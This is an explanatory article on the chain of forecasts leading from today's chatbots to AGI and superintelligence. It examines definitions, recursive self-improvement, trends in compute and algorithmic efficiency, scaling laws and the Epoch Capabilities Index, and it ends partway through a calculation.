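# From today's chatbots to AGI and superintelligence: which trends support each step

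## The claimed steps from chatbots to superintelligence

Many forecasters expect today's AI systems to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then to superintelligence, and some expect this within a few years. AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. The forecasts mostly extrapolate from measured trends, such as growth in the computing power used to train models. No single trend covers the whole path from chatbots to superintelligence, so forecasters chain several claims together.

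1. Developers put more computing power, data and research into their models.
2. The models score higher on tests.
3. They complete longer tasks by themselves.
4. They do real work that people would otherwise do.
5. They can do all cognitive work, which is AGI.
6. They do AI research.
7. That research produces better AI, which does better research, and progress speeds itself up.
8. The result is superintelligence.

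Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones happen. For example, models could keep improving on tests without getting much better at the work companies pay for.

In late 2026 "chatbot" usually means a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. A person types a request and reads the reply. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task with many steps by itself. The model proposes an action, such as running code, the surrounding software performs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The same model can be used in a chatbot or an agent, and forecasts that start from "today's chatbots" usually cover agents as well.

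Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, describes how coding changed inside one company. Until 2025, staff asked a chatbot for short pieces of code and pasted them into their editors. Then coding agents began to write and edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

### Good's argument and its present users

The last step in the chain is the oldest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the machine "the last invention that man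 need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, which did not happen. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast when he took up Good's idea in his essay *Technological Singularity*.

A failed date does not refute Good's argument, but the argument does not establish how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons the explosion could fail to follow: each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or research may have to wait for something intelligence alone does not supply, such as computing power for experiments. Good's explosion also starts with a machine that already beats every human at everything,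 while current forecasts start the process much earlier, with AI that can do the work of AI researchers.

The companies that build the models now discuss this idea under the name "recursive self-improvement", which Cunningham and colleagues trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. OpenAI discussed it in a December 2025 blog post as a potential danger if researchers do not share what they learn about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark sees internal results that outsiders do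 not, but he also works for a company that sells AI models.

People often mean different things by recursive self-improvement. Two of the economists behind the 2026 paper wrote a note on the term for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to full autonomy. In the loosest sense, it is already under way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps getting faster even though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs have stopped growing.

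### What counts as AGI, and what counts as superintelligence

The definition of AGI given at the start is demanding. It matches a milestone that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, calls "top-human-expert-dominating AI" in its quantitative forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group has mostly stopped using the term AGI when it needs to be precise.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a far lower threshold for AGI, which it defines as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot design a chip or referee a mathematics paper, so a system could meet this definition and still be a long way from replacing experts. The paper places AI at expert level across a broad range of tasks somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

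The two groups also define superintelligence differently. The AI Futures Project compares it with individuals, and requires the AI to exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 so that the experts can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. A forecast of "superintelligence by 2035" could use either definition, and would be a much larger claim under the second.

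Many forecasts begin with a third milestone, the automated coder. The AI Futures Project currently uses this term for AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. This definition at least describes a choice a company could imagine facing. The group's earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, was more demanding. It required an AI as productive as a company with 30 copies of each coder, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. Forecast dates for the two milestones are therefore not interchangeable.

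Expert forecasts for AGI depend heavily on wording, so any single "experts' date for AGI" reflects a choice of question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, but their 50% date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, and the second milestone should closely follow the first. The 69-year gap between the two answers is about five times the change since the previous survey in 2022, when the date for "every possible task" was 13 years later, even though ChatGPT was released between the surveys. The AI Futures Project reads the survey as a sign that most experts have not thought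 much about forecasting AGI, which seems fair.

### Which comes first, AGI or automated AI research

The list at the start puts AGI before AI research by AI, and so do Genewein and colleagues. They treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, though they think weak forms of it, such as AI producing training data for later models, are plausibly already happening.

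The AI Futures Project reverses the order. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to its scenario AI 2027, mainly forecasts when the leading company will have a superhuman coder. In the group's current model, AI takes over coding first, which lets a company run experiments faster. AI then acquires what the group calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, until it makes human AI researchers obsolete. AGI comes after that, while AI is improving AI, and superintelligence comes later.

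Part of this dispute is only about words. If AI reached the median human level on most tasks, then took over AI research, and then overtook the top experts in every other field, both groups could say that events had followed their order. The substantive disagreement is about how far skill at AI research carries over to law, medicine or management. Anthropic expects the skills of systems that can automate AI development to transfer to the rest of science. The AI Futures Project concedes that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough, so its placement of AGI in the sequence is based more on judgement than on data.

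Whether AGI or automated AI research comes first affects how to forecast the date of AGI. If AGI comes first, trends from the period of human-led research may be enough to date it, and a mistake about how much AI speeds up AI research would affect only the forecast of superintelligence. If automated research comes first, the date of AGI also depends on that speedup. The METR note identifies the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in its analysis.

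### What an extrapolation consists of

Every forecast of this kind combines a series of measurements, a growth rate, a threshold that counts as arrival, and an assumption that links the measured quantity to the claim.

Take the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR expresses it as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. Anthropic cites the 50% version, in which a model fails half the time on tasks of that length. The figures it gives are about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. From 90 minutes to 720 is a factor of 8, or three doublings, in twelve months. The doubling time is therefore four months. (The first of the two years was faster.)

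If the doubling time stays at four months, task length would grow from 12 hours to one working month, about 160 hours, after 3.7 doublings. That would take 15 months from March 2026, until around the middle of 2027. Anthropic also mentions an older trend with a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the same growth would take 26 months, until spring 2028.

Charts of such series nearly always have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The line is easy to extend, but the growth rate may not stay constant. Growth can slow down and level off in an S-curve, which is hard to tell from an exponential in its early part. Anthropic allows that its own curves may turn out to be S-curves, though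 it does not think so. Growth can also be hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate rises with the quantity and, on paper, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues discuss this as a possible result of recursive improvement, but note that friction in real systems typically slows growth long before that date.

The assumed shape of the growth curve can affect a forecast as much as the measured growth rate. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project preferred a faster-than-exponential curve for the time horizon. With a plain exponential and everything else unchanged, his model predicted the automated coder would arrive in 2034, five years later than with his preferred curve.

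The calculation above gives only a date for month-long tasks in METR's tests. Forecasting an automated coder also requires an assumption about which time horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo wondered in the same post whether one month at an 80% success rate would do or whether it would take a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, a little over ten doublings, which would take about three and a half years at the fast rate and six at the slow one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April 2026 he had lowered his own requirement from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast for the automated coder about six months earlier, without any new measurement of the trend.

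The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), goes further and questions whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It instead gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The threshold for uplift is much clearer because uplift directly describes what is being forecast. But uplift is harder to measure, and current estimates rely partly on employees' own guesses. Forecasters often face this tradeoff between good data and a clear threshold.

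The discussion of each step ends by grading the evidence for it as strong, partial or weak. Support is strong if the data series is long, the threshold is known, and earlier extrapolations of the series predicted later data. It is partial if one of these is missing and weak if two or more are. How long the series must be depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, so five years of data might support a five-year forecast but not a thirty-year one. A threshold is known if evidence, not just the forecaster's guess, ties a particular value to the ability in question.

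One of the project's cruder calculations would get the lowest grade. At the end of 2025, the project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at around $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The arithmetic is correct, but the forecast extends six years from only a few years of revenue on this scale, and the project itself says it is unclear what revenue would count as AGI.

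## Projecting computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency

The chain begins with inputs, which have the longest records of any step. The most familiar input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It rises when companies spend more on chips and when each dollar buys more computation. Developers also get more out of the same compute as their methods and data improve, which forecasters call algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, a third of the compute is enough to reach the same performance. Many long-range forecasts extrapolate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

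Genewein and colleagues build a typical projection from three yearly growth rates. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the last decade, investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. Multiplying the three rates gives 11.25-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which they round down to 10 to be cautious. After ten years at that rate, effective compute would be ten billion times what it is today.

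That total requires spending to keep growing for the whole decade. If yearly spending instead levels off in late 2030, the first four years still give a factor of 10,000. After that, only better chips and better algorithms contribute, and growth falls to 4-fold a year (10 ÷ 2.5), or about 4,100-fold over the remaining six years. The ten-year total is then 41 million, less than half a percent of ten billion. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even at this fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

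The growth factors being multiplied are uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computation per dollar at 1.3-fold a year. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026), an article for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd starts from the same figure but multiplies it by another 1.3 for chips better adapted to AI, which gives about 1.7-fold a year. Part of that adaptation was a switch to less precise number formats, which made chips roughly ten times as efficient. Todd doubts that such gains can continue without an ever-growing number of chip researchers.

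Genewein and colleagues put growth in the training compute of the largest models at about 4-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about 5-fold. The total computing power available for AI has grown more slowly, by about 3-fold a year on Todd's estimate. Spending on AI chips has doubled each year and their efficiency has risen 1.6-fold a year, which together give 3.2-fold growth. The largest training runs have outpaced the total by taking a growing share of it, which can't continue forever. If the largest run uses 2% of all AI computing power today, the largest run in ten years would need about 19%, assuming runs grow 4-fold a year and the total 3.2-fold. If runs grow 5-fold a year, it would need more computing power than would exist.

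### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much progress the growth in compute explains and attribute the rest to better methods. The remainder therefore also includes gains from better training data and any errors in the compute estimates.

The usual figure of 3-fold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text and the error at predicting the next word of standard texts. They started from an established scaling law,

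$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $N$ the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ the amount of training text. $E$ is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. They then let parameters and text count for more in later years, by multiplying $N$ and $D$ by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. Compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so adding the growth rates of the two factors gives the growth rate of efficiency.

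On this estimate, efficiency doubles every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or grows 2.7-fold a year. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, that is a gain of about 22,000-fold, while compute grew about a millionfold. But Ho and colleagues note that they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. New methods and bigger training runs arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, a lead author, calls this assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

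Estimates from newer models are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from many tests to place models on a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its main estimate was a 6-fold gain a year, but estimates for different model families ranged from 2-fold to 50-fold, and two other ways of analysing the data gave about 10-fold and 20-fold. Unlike the 2024 study's estimates, these include some gains from post-training, the work developers do after a model has learned to predict text, such as rewarding it for correct solutions to problems.

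The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels on a published index, Scher picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The training compute needed to reach a level fell 16-fold a year by the median line and 57-fold by a weighted average. Results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the lowest came from just two models released five weeks apart. A reader objected that two inefficiently trained models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, drove the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

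Scher notes that he measured catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Catching up can be much easier than getting there first, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed 3% of its training compute. Nobody could have trained it with so little compute before the larger model existed. Catch-up rates are useful for forecasting how quickly competitors will copy a capability, but using them to project the progress of the leading models would give too high an estimate.

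At the low end, Hans Gundlach of MIT finds in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithmic efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year when model size and data stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

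| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Model size and data held fixed | 1.6x |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2 at predicting text, 2019–2026 | about 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on many tests | 6x (2x to 50x) |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x (2x to 50x) |
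| Scher's best guess for MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities | 20x (2x to 200x) |

This spread comes partly from measuring different things and partly from uncertainty. Ho says his own figure could change from day to day. Replacing 3 with 1.6 in the product at the start of this section gives 6-fold growth a year, and replacing it with 10 gives 37.5-fold growth. After ten years, the two projections differ by a factor of about 90 million.

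### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that algorithmic efficiency grows with time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that much of it may grow with compute instead. To find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain, they started with a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements gave less than a 2-fold gain. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced after 2017, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves most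 of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale because its error falls faster as compute rises. But error fell at almost the same rate in a modern transformer and in one without the improvements made since 2017, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

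A second change whose value grows with scale is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. An influential 2020 paper recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. The 2022 Chinchilla paper, named after its model, showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 rule wastes little compute in a small training run but more in a large one.

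Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the efficiency gain is 352-fold from the change from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total when measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

This creates a problem for anyone who extrapolates a measured rate. Suppose developers adopt a feature that always halves the compute a transformer needs, and afterwards only train bigger models. Their efficiency gain over a plain transformer stays at 2-fold, but their gain over an LSTM appears to grow by 63% a year, even though nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that exponential progress measured against an old design does not guarantee progress over current models.

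Their numbers also show what might happen if compute grew more slowly. They assume that compute grew 4.1-fold a year, so an efficiency gain of 63% a year means that efficiency rises with roughly the cube root of compute. In the earlier case, where investment levels off in late 2030, better chips would still raise compute 1.5-fold a year, but efficiency would rise only about 1.14-fold, the cube root of 1.5. Effective compute would then grow 1.7-fold a year instead of 4-fold, and the ten-year increase would be around 250,000-fold instead of 41 million-fold. This extreme case assumes that every efficiency gain depends on scale and that nobody finds a new one.

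The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 depend on extending the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude of compute, which Ho calls heroic. The share of the two large changes stayed above half when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way, so the qualitative result is more robust than the figure of 3,360. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and notes that some advances show little benefit until developers scale them up. Developers short of compute might therefore never discover which ideas work, which would also slow research.

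But the experiments left out training data and post-training, which may have driven much of the recent progress. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain. He thinks better data is the more likely reason. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for post-training.

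### GPT-5 and the missing compute figures

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest example of progress without a larger training run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, a finding the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats. Yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one with PhD-level science questions, so a forecast based on training compute alone would have wrongly predicted a weaker model.

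Todd's explanation for such cases is that companies moved compute towards rewarding models for correct solutions, which they found brought larger gains than further training on text. This kind of training used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. For about two years, it could therefore grow much faster than total training compute, but that can't happen again now that it has the largest share. GPT-5 is thus evidence that capabilities can rise for a while without more training compute, but not that they can do so for a decade.

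It has also become harder to tell whether the trend in training compute still holds. Companies do not publish the training compute of their closed models, so Scher had to leave many of them out of his analysis. Ho finds too little public data on post-training compute to calculate its growth rate. When Anthropic's Mythos performed well above the trend in 2026, Todd says the leading explanation was a significantly larger training run on text. This explanation is inferred from the model's performance, so forecasters who use Mythos as evidence that more compute improves performance are reasoning in a circle.

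### Whether the inputs can keep growing after 2030

Todd thinks the inputs can grow at roughly their present rates until at least 2028 and will probably hit limits soon afterwards. He expects a final training run in 2028 to cost around $6 billion, on a cluster of chips costing about $60 billion. Large technology companies can afford this. Another hundredfold increase would take trillions of dollars, which only AI revenue in the trillions could justify. He puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year and reports that its growth sped up from 3-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026.

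Even with enough money, chip production may limit the growth of computing power. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all of the leading AI chips. Until recently, most of its advanced capacity went to mobile phone chips, so AI chip production could grow quickly by taking over that capacity. AI chips now use about half of it, and after one more doubling their production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines to print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes sufficiently advanced ones. Todd thinks ASML's output could limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). Ninefold growth, which now takes two years, would then take about five.

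Electricity is a softer limit, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI and companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. At current chip sales, AI would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold expansion would bring that to at least 40%. Building enough power plants for that would take years, and regulators may block some of them.

Todd is less worried about a shortage of training data than the field once was. A model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, and developers can train the next model on the attempts that reached the right answer. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Such data is slower and more expensive to produce for business strategy and other work with unclear answers.

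The supply of researchers is also limited. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress requires a growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Todd expects the supply of talent to become a problem in the early 2030s. If growth in compute and the workforce both slow sharply, he estimates that progress that takes two years at today's pace could take five to seven.

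Todd concludes that between 2028 and 2032, either AI will earn enough to pay for its own expansion and do enough research to make up for a shortage of human researchers, or progress will slow. He grants that the slowdown would be gradual. Compute growing by 50% a year would still increase almost 60-fold in a decade. Trillions in AI revenue could also fund many times the $150 billion that TSMC has spent on new capacity and equipment over the last five years.

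Spending in 2026 shows no sign of the slowdown yet. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page updated in November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, both faster than the 2.5-fold growth in investment that Genewein and colleagues assume. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums also cover serving customers, and one company can grow faster than the industry by taking chips that others would have used. Still, revenue is growing faster than compute spending at both companies, so money does not currently look like the main constraint.

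Extending the same figures supports Todd's view that the pace cannot last much beyond 2030. If its compute spending grew 4-fold a year, Anthropic alone would spend $160 billion a year by late 2027, more than TSMC's capital spending of the last five years combined. By late 2029 it would spend $2.6 trillion, and a year later $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the present world economy. With 2.5-fold annual growth, it would still reach $1.6 trillion by late 2030. Growth has to slow around then unless AI transforms the economy first. The exact year is much less certain and depends mostly on the estimate for ASML, which Todd bases on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel and on the AI Futures Project's similar forecast.

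The evidence is strong that computing power for AI will keep growing about 3-fold a year until 2028. The data cover more than a decade, and researchers in 2022 found training compute doubling about every six months, close to later estimates. This projection concerns only inputs, so it does not depend on a capability threshold. Support for continued gains in algorithmic efficiency of at least 3-fold a year is partial. The record is long, but researchers disagree on the rate and on how much of it depends on growing compute. Support for the ten-billion-fold increase over ten years is weak. It requires efficiency gains that may shrink when compute growth slows, and investment growth well past the point where chip production probably limits it.

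## Turning more computing power into higher test scores

Forecasters care about effective compute because they expect it to make models more capable. They can check this using a model's error at predicting text or its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Prediction error follows compute closely, but nobody can infer particular abilities from it. Benchmark scores follow compute less closely but measure those abilities more directly.

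### What scaling laws predict

The scaling law in the previous section comes from the 2022 Chinchilla paper. With the constants from that paper filled in, it reads

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $L$ is again the prediction error, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the three terms are 1.69, 0.083 and 0.163, about 1.94 in total. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take about a hundred times the compute and give 1.81. The part of the error that developers can remove halves, but the total falls by only 6%.

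The formula does not show what a model with an error of 1.81 could do that a model with 1.94 could not. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the company's own prediction errors as log-perplexity on its internal code. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

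Abilities can also improve while prediction error stays the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, rose from 126 to 153. Most of that gain must have come from post-training and from reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Pachocki himself says that reasoning greatly improves ability without lowering perplexity. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Still, a law that forecasts only prediction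 error would not have forecast most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

Less is public about how performance scales with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, whether the compute was used for reinforcement learning or for thinking longer about each answer. OpenAI did not include the amounts of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-curves to their own training runs and could predict the later part of a long run from its earlier part. The curves had to level off somewhere because the percentage of problems solved cannot exceed 100, but some training methods levelled off well below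 others.

Longer thinking uses extra computing power on every question, while training is done only once. For now, there is room for longer thinking. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for their raw computing power.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

A single benchmark can track progress only until the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. Researchers call this saturation. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* gives it as the reason for creating the ECI, which draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model.

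No model has taken all the tests, so Epoch AI can't simply average the scores. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which assumes that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

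Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test. Model B scores 95% on the old test and 10% on a new one, and model C has taken only the new test and scores 50%. If $a$ is 1 for both tests and the old test's difficulty is 0, the formula gives A a capability of 2.2 and B a capability of 2.9. Since B scores 10% on the new test, that test's difficulty must be 5.1. C's capability is also 5.1, because a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. We can therefore compare C with A, although they have no test in common. The comparison depends entirely on B, so one bad score for B would shift C's estimated capability as well.

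Finally, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These two numbers are arbitrary, and Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Old scores also change by about a point when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one.

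| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose 17 points in thirteen months, or about 16 a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 a year, based on models that set a record when they came out, the last of which was Claude Fable 5. Extended to the day of Astra's release, Epoch AI's line gives 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. This successfully predicted a score close to Astra's, though only three months ahead. For 19 November 2026, the same line gives 168.3. By then, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the index. Epoch AI had also changed the index's statistical method, so later scores may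 not be quite comparable with this line.

### New trend or one-time gain

Progress was slower before reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained only 6 points a year. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the rate of 14 points a year will continue or is a temporary effect of a single invention.

With reasoning, the index jumped and then also rose faster than before. The jump was almost 5 points in September 2024, judging by the distance between Epoch AI's two lines. If the index had then returned to its old slope of 6 points a year, it would have reached about 150 by September 2026, but GPT-5 had already reached that level a year earlier.

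Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and comparing how well each predicted later data. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well, and within a few years these would give much higher forecasts than a straight line. A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions for which companies have not specifically trained their models. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up could be hard to detect.

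The timing does not fit reasoning perfectly either, so reasoning is probably not the whole explanation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, observes that the faster trend in time horizons began around February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and that several models without reasoning fit the faster trend. The ECI has a similar pattern. GPT-4 went unbeaten for almost a year, which lowers the average for its group. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, models without reasoning gained 11 points, which is closer to the new rate than to the old one. (GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, and each of these scores is uncertain by several points.)

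A one-time gain can also be spread over several years. On Todd's account of GPT-5, compute for reinforcement learning could not keep growing so rapidly, which suggested a slowdown in 2026. Instead, the index rose 12 points in the nine months from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, slightly faster than before. According to Mowshowitz, training on text began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. The index has kept rising at a roughly steady rate while the source of progress changed. This makes an abrupt return to 6 points a year less likely, but it also means that the 14 points do not reflect one stable process that forecasters understand.

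### A check that is partly circular

The growth of the index can be compared with the growth of its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take one unit of the natural logarithm of compute to be worth about 6.5 ECI points, which makes a doubling worth 4.5 points. The projection by Genewein and colleagues has effective compute growing 11.25-fold a year. Together these give

$$6.5 \times \ln 11.25 \approx 15.7$$

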